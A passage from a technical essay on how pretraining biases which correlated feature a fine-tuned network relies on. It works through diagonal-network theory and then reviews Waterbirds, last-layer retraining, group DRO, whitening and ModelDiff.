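(The theorem as printed has γ² where this formula has 2γ². The derivation in the paper's appendix leads to 2γ², and so does an earlier formula for the case of very small c, from Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*.)

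A larger k_d lowers the penalty for using a feature. When z is small compared with √k, the penalty is approximately z²/(2√k), so doubling √k halves it. When z is large, the penalty is approximately (|z|/2) · (log(4|z|/√k) − 1), so it falls only logarithmically as k grows. A feature used heavily in pretraining has a large p_d, and hence a large k_d.

### Two features that fit equally well

We can work out the bird example from the theorem, although Anguita and colleagues don't apply it to ambiguous labels. Suppose b and g are both +1 on every fine-tuning image of a waterbird and −1 on every one of a landbird, and the network has to output the same values. The two weights must then sum to 1.

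At the minimum, the penalty must have the same slope for both features. If it didn't, moving a little weight from one to the other would lower the total. The slope of q_k at z is ½ · arcsinh(2z/√k), so equal slopes require

β_b / β_g = √k_b / √k_g

Now let c = 0.001 and λ = 0, and suppose pretraining gave the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. With γ = 0,

√k_b = 0.002 · (1 + √(1 + 1,000,000)) ≈ 2.002

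√k_g = 0.002 · (1 + 1) = 0.004

The bird therefore gets 2.002/2.006, or about 0.998, of the total weight. If γ = 1, both constants increase by 2, to 4.002 and 2.004, and the bird's share drops to about 0.67. (The printed version of the formula gives 0.75.) If pretraining used neither feature, the constants are equal and so are the weights.

The split between β_b and β_g matters only when the features disagree. For example, a waterbird on land scores β_b − β_g, so the model classifies it correctly only if β_b is greater than β_g.

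| Pretraining weights (bird, background) | γ | Bird weight | Background weight | Score for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | +0.996 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | −0.996 |

Accuracy would not distinguish the second row from the third, because both networks classify the image correctly, though the third would make more mistakes in a noisier task. The fourth row is probably closest to a real backbone, which represents both birds and scenery. In that row, pretraining made the bird perfectly usable but made the background three times as prominent, and the network misclassifies the mismatched image.

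The split also doesn't depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. The two features are identical on the data, so they always receive the same gradient, and their weights grow in a constant ratio. Stopping early would give a smaller total weight but the same preference.

### A background that is stronger in the data

Two features in a real image are rarely equally strong. Suppose the background feature takes the values ±2 instead of ±1, while the bird feature is still ±1. The network needs a background weight of only 0.5 to fit the labels without the bird, which makes the background the easier feature to use. The condition on the weights becomes β_b + 2β_g = 1. The same method gives the split between the two features, but the equation must be solved numerically.

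With c = 0.001 and no pretraining, the background accounts for about 98% of the score. This is a mild version of simplicity bias, since a twofold difference in strength leads to almost total reliance on one feature. If pretraining gives the bird a weight of 1 and γ = 0, the bird instead accounts for about 99% of the score. The fine-tuning data and architecture are the same in both cases, so pretraining alone reverses the preference.

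### When pretraining matters and when it doesn't

The size of the effect depends on c, λ and γ. To describe this dependence, Anguita and colleagues use two measures from Lippl and Lindsey. The *ℓ-order* describes how quickly the penalty grows with a feature's weight. When it is 1, the penalty is proportional to the weight, which favours solutions that use few features, and when it is 2, the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, which favours spreading the weight over many features. The *pretraining dependence* describes how much the penalty falls as p_d increases. It is 0 if pretraining has no influence and −1 if doubling p_d halves the penalty.

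The sum of the two measures always lies between 1 and 2, so a network can't have both the strongest possible preference for few features and the strongest possible preference for pretrained ones. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes within these limits. They use "rich" for training that substantially changes the features and "lazy" for training that mostly fits a linear model to unchanged features.

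The last two columns of the table apply the theorem to the bird example, with c = 0.001 and pretraining weights of 1 for the bird and 0 for the background. They give the percentage of the score that comes from the bird.

| Regime | Penalty | Example setting | Equal strength | Background twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Close to Σ β_d² / \|p_d\| | λ = 0.999, γ = 0 | 99.8% | 99% |
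| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate | λ = −0.9, γ = 0 | 99.8% | 93% |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | Close to Σ \|β_d\| | λ = −0.999999, γ = 0 | 99.8% | 1% |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | Close to Σ β_d² | λ = 0, γ = 10 | 50% | 20% |

Pretraining has little influence when either γ or c is large. A large γ adds the same large amount to every feature's constant, which outweighs the differences that pretraining left. A large c makes the initial weights so big that pretraining barely changes their relative sizes. The network then spreads its weight much as it would have if pretraining had used neither feature.

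When λ is close to −1, by contrast, the hidden weights are tiny even after pretraining, so fine-tuning has to build up every feature almost from nothing. If the background is the stronger feature, the model relies on it. But if the two features are equally strong, the pretrained one still gets 99.8% of the weight, even though Anguita and colleagues call this regime pretraining-independent. The penalty Σ |β_d| is the same for every split between two equally strong features, so very small leftover differences determine the split, and with γ = 0 these still favour the bird. Complete correlation between equally strong features is therefore a special case in which pretraining can matter even when it has almost no effect on ordinary generalisation.

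For ordinary tasks, the best regime depends on how the new task relates to the old one. Anguita and colleagues calculated the expected error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, and checked the results by training networks with 5,000 input features. Networks close to the rich, pretraining-independent regime did best when the two tasks shared no features. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime was best when the tasks used exactly the same features, and the rich, pretraining-dependent regime was best when the new task used only a few of the old ones. The relative scale mattered little when there wasn't enough pretraining data to learn the old task well, because there was not much worth reusing.

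### Evidence from ResNets and Transformers

To see whether the same parameters matter in realistic networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. They imitated λ by multiplying the initial weights of the early layers by a factor κ, c by rescaling the weights of the whole network, and γ by rescaling those of the final layer after pretraining.

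The results mostly agreed with the theory. Making the early layers smaller than usual improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and making the whole network larger reduced it. A smaller final layer helped at intermediate amounts of fine-tuning data. The ordering of the κ values was not always consistent, but a small κ also helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the categories, and when the fine-tuning images were photographs of house numbers.

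In the pretraining-dependent rich regime, fine-tuning should reduce the number of dimensions a layer's representations use, and most of the remaining dimensions should be ones that were there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had this effect on the last ResNet layer under all three manipulations.

The Transformer experiment used modular arithmetic, in which a result wraps around after reaching a fixed number called the modulus. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a Transformer with one hidden layer on addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli: these three, three that share prime factors with them, and three that don't. A smaller initial embedding generally gave lower error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, presumably because the model could reuse less of what it had learned.

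These experiments are good evidence that initial scales affect how much a network reuses its pretrained features. They are much weaker evidence about ambiguous data, because the labels were not built to fit two competing rules and the tests measured ordinary accuracy. A direct test would teach a network one feature in pretraining, fine-tune it on data where a second feature fits equally well, and vary κ or γ to see whether the feature it uses when the two disagree changes as predicted.

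Lippl and Lindsey address the question somewhat more directly, because they measured which features fine-tuned networks used. In diagonal networks with 1,000 inputs, the fine-tuned solutions put more of their weight on features from pretraining when fine-tuning data were scarce. Scarce data are ambiguous in the sense that many combinations of features fit them, and the networks favoured features they had used in pretraining. They could still learn new features. When the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared 20 or 30 of their 40 features, fine-tuning did better than both training from scratch and training only the output layer.

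They also studied nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In these networks, a pretrained feature helped even if it only resembled the one the new task needed, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means the same direction), but only if the two features had similar magnitudes. This suggests that pretraining can influence which feature a model adopts even if the backbone hasn't learned that exact feature. The penalty they derived for these networks assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights as little as possible, which they regard as a useful approximation to gradient descent.

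Their experiments with deeper networks also show that the best weight scale before fine-tuning depends on the architecture. Shrinking all the weights improved a ResNet-18, but scaling them up or down made a vision transformer worse. With its ordinary weights, the transformer already seemed to be in the regime where fine-tuning selects a few pretrained features.

### Easy features in a learned representation

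In the diagonal model, a feature is salient after pretraining because the pretraining task gave it a large weight. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that features can differ in salience even when a network has learned them equally well and its task requires them equally.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of a string of binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new strings, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The gap narrowed when they trained the hard feature first, though the easy one still explained more. Features present in only 10% of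 the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

This imbalance affected later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, and the labels did less to distinguish between them, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

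A small calculation suggests why this could happen in the linear case. Suppose a frozen representation contains two perfectly correlated features, one three times as large as the other. Among the linear classifiers that fit the labels, the one with the smallest squared weights gives the larger feature three times the weight. Since it is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the score, or 90% of the total. The ratio of the contributions equals the ratio of the variances. This is also why whitening features (removing their correlations and giving them equal variance) before fitting a linear probe can help, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

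But the easier feature isn't always more salient. In images of single objects with different colours, textures and shapes, ResNets represented shape most strongly even though colour was the fastest to learn. Convolutional networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) represented colour most strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues put three objects in each image and asked for relations between them, the ResNets' preference for shape disappeared. Task difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to what a pretrained backbone will favour. Measuring salience in the backbone itself is better, and this is also the idea behind *extractability* in work on language models.

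### Limits of the model

A diagonal network can change how much it uses a feature, but it can't combine inputs into a new one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) criticizes linear theories of fine-tuning in general for this limitation, and analyses a nonlinear network that has to learn a feature its pretraining didn't provide. How much this limitation matters depends on how much fine-tuning changes a network. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the leading singular vectors of pretrained weight matrices, which are roughly the main directions in which a layer transforms its input, stay almost the same during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems mostly to reweight existing directions, which makes the diagonal model more plausible for a large pretrained network than for a small one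 that starts from random weights.

The even split is also too optimistic for training from scratch, because it assumes that both features are ready-made inputs of equal strength. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the network has to construct the core feature, and the spurious feature inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

The two-feature example also overstates the effect of exceptions. One correctly labelled waterbird on land adds the condition β_b − β_g = 1, so the only solution is a bird weight of 1 and a background weight of 0, regardless of pretraining. A real network can instead memorise that photograph using its other features.

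The partial reset is another simplification. It erases the sign of each pretraining weight, so it makes no difference whether the pretraining task treated a feature as evidence for or against its label. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse a similar network that starts fine-tuning from its pretrained predictions. In the limit where each feature's two layers have equally large weights, the main part of the penalty is

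Σ |β_d| over features that pretraining did not use + Σ ( |β_d| − sign(p_d) · β_d ) over features that it did

A pretrained feature carries no penalty if its weight keeps the same sign, and a penalty of twice its absolute weight if the sign reverses. In the bird example with equally strong features, if pretraining gave the bird a small positive weight and the background none, fine-tuning puts essentially all the weight on the bird. If pretraining gave the bird a negative weight, using it for the new labels carries a penalty of 2 per unit, compared with 1 for the background, so the background gets all the weight. With the reset, fine-tuning would have favored the bird in both cases. The reset is probably the better description when someone replaces the last layer for a new set of labels, and the version without it is probably better when a model keeps its original output layer.

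Neither version favors the feature that the task's designers intended. Declèves and colleagues point out that their penalty treats relevant and irrelevant pretrained features alike. Enough noise-free data can still correct reliance on an irrelevant feature, but if that feature is completely correlated with the intended one, more data of the same kind can't. If pretraining made the background salient rather than the bird, the same formulas predict that fine-tuning will strengthen reliance on the background.

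## Waterbirds and last-layer retraining

Researchers can calculate how training divides a diagonal network's score between the bird and the background. Real image networks are too complicated for that, so researchers infer the division from the network's mistakes and from how well a new last layer performs when trained on its features. Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, the dataset behind the bird example.

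### The pictures and the four groups

The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs that records each bird's species and marks which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled a bird as a waterbird if its species was on their list of seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) or waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes), and as a landbird otherwise. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have a matching background.

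| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training sizes, but their description lists the groups in an order that makes waterbirds on water the largest. This is almost certainly a slip. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, and the table in Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, agrees. (The 5% rule can't settle the matter, since 184 is 5% of 3,682 and 56 is 5% of 1,113 whichever kind of bird is which.)

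The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set but has more than twice as many waterbirds on land, because its backgrounds are balanced. Last-layer retraining depends heavily on these extra examples, but Sagawa and colleagues warned that a validation set in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data.

### Birds on a grey background

Because the birds are cut-outs, experimenters can remove the background. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of the training set. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

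| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the training data, the network classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. But it recognised birds on plain grey backgrounds about as well as a network trained on balanced backgrounds did.

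The score from the two-feature example, w_b · b + w_g · g, helps explain this. A grey background makes g roughly zero, so the network is right whenever b is reliable and w_b is positive, however large w_g is. The 94% accuracy is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be, because the network's own last layer produced it. It shows that the network was using the bird, although the background outweighed it on many mismatched pictures.

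Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether the two contributions add up. They found that the network's output for a full picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A two-term score is therefore a reasonable description of this network, at least on these pasted pictures.

In their reversed task, where the network had to predict the background, the worst group scored 36.1% at complete correlation, about as low as in the original task. With complete correlation, the two tasks have the same training labels and differ only in how the test is marked, so an answer on a mismatched picture that is wrong in one task is right in the other. A network that always followed the background would therefore do well on the reversed task. Together, the two scores suggest that the network's answer matched the bird on about 38% of one mismatched group and about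 64% of the other, though this is rough because the scores come from separate training runs. The lower figure probably belongs to waterbirds on land, since landbirds dominate the training set. Averaged over the two groups, the network followed the bird about half the time and the background the other half.

This result is closer to the diagonal model's prediction for two features that are both salient after pretraining than to the extreme simplicity bias of small networks on Dominoes, which always followed the digit when the features conflicted.

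The network in the last row of the table was fine-tuned on images without backgrounds, so it had no chance to learn there that backgrounds predict the label. Adding them at test time still cut its worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. Some of the accuracy loss in the other rows may therefore also come from unfamiliar or distracting scenery rather than from a learned shortcut.

### The retraining procedure

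If the backbone represents the bird well and the last layer weights it badly, replacing the last layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR. It works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the skewed training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the validation images through the backbone and save the 2,048 features it produces for each one.
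3. Keep all the validation images from the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the others. This gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total, with no correlation between bird and background.
4. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 on these images.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the bird from the features.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

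The regression in step 5 minimises

‖w‖₁ + C · Σ log( 1 + exp( −y_i (w · z_i + a) ) )

where z_i is the feature vector of image i, y_i is +1 or −1, a is a constant offset, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which is useful when there are four times as many features as images. To choose C, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation set and measured worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted it using the whole set.

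Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that is right 95% of the time. Retraining without the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to only 87.7%.

Retraining more of the network didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last residual block from scratch on the balanced images, and 35.6% when they retrained every layer. A few hundred images are enough to reweight bird features the network already has, but far too few to teach it those features.

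The retrained score also varies much less than the original one. Across eight combinations of training settings, the network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. The network that scored 24.1% reached 88.0% with a new last layer. Small changes in training can therefore change the ordinary score a lot without much effect on the features.

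The backbone doesn't need exceptions in its fine-tuning data. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed both mismatched groups before fine-tuning, then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity faces and the spurious feature is gender, a backbone fine-tuned without the exceptions did better than one fine-tuned with them (89.0% versus 80.7%). This is probably because a network memorises the exceptions in its training set. Its features then separate those images too easily, so the images are poor data for fitting a new last layer.

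### Networks that never trained on Waterbirds

A fine-tuned model's good bird features could come from the fine-tuning or from ImageNet pretraining. To separate the two, Izmailov and colleagues skipped fine-tuning the backbone and trained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced validation images. This model scored 88.2% on its worst group, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the backbone on Waterbirds first.

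Fine-tuning made little difference for ConvNeXt Large, a stronger and more modern convolutional network, which scored 94% without any training of its backbone on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the bird species in Waterbirds, so it had in effect already learned most of the task from labelled examples.

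Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of comparison on two image datasets and included networks that started from random weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on MultiNLI, a text dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after retraining the last layer on balanced data.

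| Dataset and network | Pretrained, not fine-tuned | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 53.9 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 37.4 | 73.8 | 45.4 |

On Waterbirds, pretraining without fine-tuning beats training from scratch by about 35 points, while on the other two datasets training from scratch does better. BERT's pretrained features alone are barely more useful than guessing among three answers, although pretrained weights are still a far better starting point for fine-tuning than random weights.

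The obvious difference between the datasets is size. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770, so a network can learn about hair from CelebA itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also give this explanation. The content of the pretraining data matters too, because a network can learn to tell bird species apart from ImageNet, which is much less relevant to hair colour.

Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of the network without pretraining from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is only slightly better than random guessing. Unlike the pretrained network, this one has hardly learned to recognise birds, so a new last layer can't help it much.

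Satellite images are an intermediate case. In the FMOW dataset, a network has to recognise 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world, some with far fewer images than others. Izmailov and colleagues found that training on the satellite images improved the features of every network they tried, but a ResNet-50 that started from random weights was much worse than the pretrained networks. Pretraining gave the networks a good starting point, but they had to learn their final features from the satellite images. On CelebA, the gap between random and pretrained weights was much smaller. Even so, ConvNeXt XLarge, a very large network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 88.3% on CelebA without training on any of its faces, compared with 92.2% for the best network that did.

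The kind of pretraining mattered less for last-layer retraining than for the disagreement methods. Izmailov and colleagues found that ImageNet labels gave the best ResNet-50 features, but that pretraining without labels was highly competitive. Benoit and colleagues found that some self-supervised backbones did no better than random weights when they ran DivDis on Waterbirds-CC. The two results are compatible if these backbones represent the bird less saliently, because a last layer fitted to balanced labels can use a weakly represented feature, while ambiguous labels don't particularly favor it.

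### Why Izmailov and colleagues reject the benchmark

A study of feature learning should measure what a network learns from skewed data. On Waterbirds, a ConvNeXt that learned nothing from the skewed data scored higher than group DRO, a leading method for such data, which reached about 91% with a ResNet-50. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

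Their survey of 78 networks on Waterbirds supports the same conclusion. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly in line with average accuracy on ordinary test data, so a better network was simply better at recognising the birds. Before retraining, there was no such clear relation, and many networks had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% regardless of their average accuracy.

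The choice of backbone can also matter more than the choice of method. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on both ImageNet-22k and standard ImageNet got 88.9% accuracy on its worst group with ordinary training and no correction, and retraining its last layer raised this to 97.2%.

Researchers still use Waterbirds with pretrained models. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used it in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* to study strong pretrained networks that learn from the labels of a weaker one. In their theory, both networks can represent the core feature, but the weaker one mixes it more heavily with the features that distinguish the groups. The theory shows that the strong network always benefits from enough of these labels if exceptions are equally common in the weak network's training data and in the images it labels. If exceptions are more common in one than the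 other, the benefit can disappear. For this question, it matters less whether Waterbirds is a good test of feature learning, because the theory assumes good pretrained features. A comparison between two particular networks would still partly reflect how well each could already distinguish the birds after pretraining.

### What group DRO changes

Group DRO is the method for which Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, but group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

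min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g. The method requires a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation or early stopping, because a large network can otherwise fit every training image, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group.

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO makes networks learn birds better. They took networks trained with group DRO and networks trained the ordinary way, and retrained the last layer of each on the same balanced images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 91.1% for ordinary training and fell from 90.7% to 89.9% for group DRO with early stopping. Retraining eliminated group DRO's advantage of more than 20 points, so most of that advantage must have come from the last layer.

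After last-layer retraining, none of the methods tested for reweighting groups or classes improved on ordinary training by more than about two points on any of six datasets. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite dataset, where the validation images were more recent than the training images. Group DRO had apparently found nearly the best last-layer weights for features that ordinary training would have learned anyway.

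Regularisation gave a similar result on CelebA. Training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) produced the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. A setting that lowers worst-group accuracy before retraining can therefore leave the features intact or even slightly better.

These comparisons suggest that when pretraining has already supplied the core feature, methods that appear to teach it mostly adjust how much the last layer uses it. Because the comparisons all started from pretrained networks, they don't rule out that group DRO improves features in other settings.

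### The need for pictures that break the correlation

Last-layer retraining resolves the ambiguity with 532 new labels rather than the original ones. In half of the newly labeled pictures, the bird and background don't match. Someone also has to identify the spurious feature and label it to balance the groups. The method can't be used on a task where the spurious feature always matches the label, because there are no mismatched examples to balance the groups with.

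The chest X-ray data are close to that situation. Izmailov and colleagues found no images for the fourth group, healthy patients with a drain, so they fitted the last layer on all the validation images without balancing them. The worst-group score (area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) rose only from 68.8 to 71.6.

Retraining the last layer also can't always change a network's preference much. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images in which an object's shape suggests one category and its texture another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of them by shape. Refitting its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those altered images gave 81.4%. The ImageNet backbone evidently contained some usable shape information, but a new last layer achieved much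 less than full training.

### Coloured patches on skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the procedure to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To get the missing combination, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set.

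| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst before retraining. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the improvement is 13 points rather than 21. That is still substantial, though the retrained network raises many more false alarms.

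Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded mainly to the patch and some only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The retrained last layer kept some of these mixed features, and Le and colleagues conclude that retraining had not removed all reliance on the patches.

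The maps alone are weak evidence for this, as Le and colleagues partly acknowledge, because such maps may be inaccurate. A mixed feature also needn't do any harm, because a linear classifier can subtract another feature that responds only to the patch. The accuracies are more worrying. After retraining, the model classified malignant lesions with a patch about 13 points more accurately than those without one, and it also classified benign lesions more accurately when they had a patch. A single "patch" feature can't count as evidence for both diagnoses. The retraining images, which were made to break one shortcut, may have introduced another. Every pasted patch in them was on a malignant lesion and every real patch was next to a benign one, so the new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

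### When the core feature is the noisier one

In Waterbirds, the bird (the core feature) determines the label exactly, while the background (the spurious feature) doesn't match the label 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that this is a favourable case, because ordinary training learns the core feature well only when it predicts the label with less noise than the spurious feature does.

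They prove this for a linear network with two layers that predicts a number instead of a class. The label is a function of the core feature plus noise with variance η_core². The spurious feature is the label plus noise with variance η_spu², but at test time it is only noise. The weights that minimise the training loss put a share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

on the core feature and 1 − α on the spurious one. If the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious noise variance 4, the core share is 0.8. If the variances are the other way round, it is 0.2.

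The backbone may combine the core and spurious features into one, which limits last-layer retraining. Suppose it outputs a single number that is 0.2 times the core feature plus 0.8 times the spurious feature. The new last layer can multiply that number by 5 to restore the core feature to full strength, but this also multiplies the spurious part, which is now pure noise, by 5. A smaller multiplier adds less noise but recovers less of the core feature.

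Ye and colleagues show that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training and retraining is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. In the example with variances 1 and 4, the error is at most 25% above the best possible. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error instead, and retraining can do far worse than the best possible predictor.

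They also tested this on Dominoes images with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning improved the accuracy of a retrained last layer when the core picture, such as a vehicle, was the less noisy feature. When the core picture was noisier, fine-tuning made the features worse than the pretrained ones. Their remedy is to find prominent features without using the labels, freeze them, and train only the rest on the labels, so that skewed labels can't erase them.

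When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, its noise is zero, so the formula gives the core feature a share of zero if that feature has any noise. If both features are noise-free, as on Waterbirds without exceptions, the formula becomes 0/0 and doesn't determine the split. The starting weights can then matter a great deal, which fits the success of pretrained networks on Waterbirds. The formula also suggests that this success may not carry over to tasks where experts disagree about the correct label, as they often do in medicine.

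### Feature scale and whitening

A linear classifier fitted to a frozen backbone favours large features, as in the earlier example where one feature was three times as large as another. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, from September 2026, analyses the classifier with the smallest squared weights among those that separate the training labels. Logistic regression approaches this classifier when its penalty on large weights is very weak.

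Describe the features by uncorrelated directions, where direction k has variance λ_k. Let v_k be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The classifier then minimises

Σ v_k² / λ_k

subject to getting every training image right by a fixed margin. The penalty on using a direction therefore shrinks as its variance grows.

Whitening removes this preference by giving every direction the same variance. The standardisation in step 4 of the retraining procedure does not, because it rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations between them. If two hundred features all respond to water, water still has their combined influence after standardisation.

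The experiments used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, with linear probes fitted to the skewed training images without group labels. Whitening the features improved worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over leaving them unchanged and by 23.6 points over standardising them. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no clear difference on MultiNLI. A newer backbone, a vision transformer with self-supervised DINO pretraining, gave broadly similar results on the image datasets, except that standardisation worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

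Those experiments also used a more realistic validation set with only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset contains 52 images, about a tenth of what Kirichenko and colleagues had. Whitening improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds here too. The scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the validation set is smaller.

Whitening can't resolve a complete ambiguity, however. One of the paper's theorems gives the weights that a whitened classifier approaches in a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With the paper's noise level, and a spurious feature that agrees with the label on 90% of examples, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the spurious one about 0.02, however large the spurious feature's scale. At 99% agreement, the same formulas give 0.83 and 0.16. As agreement approaches 100%, both contributions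 approach 0.5. The classifier favours the bird because some training examples have a background that doesn't match the label, and whitening only stops the scale of the background feature from outweighing those examples.

Whitening assumes that the larger feature is the spurious one, which is not always true. The paper acknowledges this assumption and suggests that it may be why whitening did not help on MultiNLI. If pretraining had made birds more prominent than scenery in the backbone's features, whitening would remove the bird's advantage.

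## The same network with and without ImageNet pretraining

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds measures reliance on one spurious feature, the background, because Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by it. The photographs contain other cues that could predict the label, and pretraining could change a network's reliance on any of them. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to find such changes without a prior list of cues. One of its case studies compares ResNet-50s fine-tuned on Waterbirds from ImageNet weights with ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds from scratch.

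### Comparing networks by the training images they depend on

If two networks use different features, their predictions should depend on different training images. A network that recognises a warbler by its colour will depend on training pictures that contain yellow, while one that recognises it by shape will depend on pictures of similar birds. ModelDiff measures this dependence as follows:

1. Train a network on a random half of the 4,795 training images, and record the margin by which it favours the correct class on each test image. Repeat this 50,000 times for each kind of network.
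2. For each test image, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were in the half. Its 4,795 coefficients are the image's *datamodel*. A large coefficient means that including that training image changes the prediction a lot.
3. Scale every datamodel to length 1. Then take the datamodel θ₁ from one kind of network and remove the part that lies along θ₂, the datamodel for the same test image from the other kind: r = θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂) θ₂.
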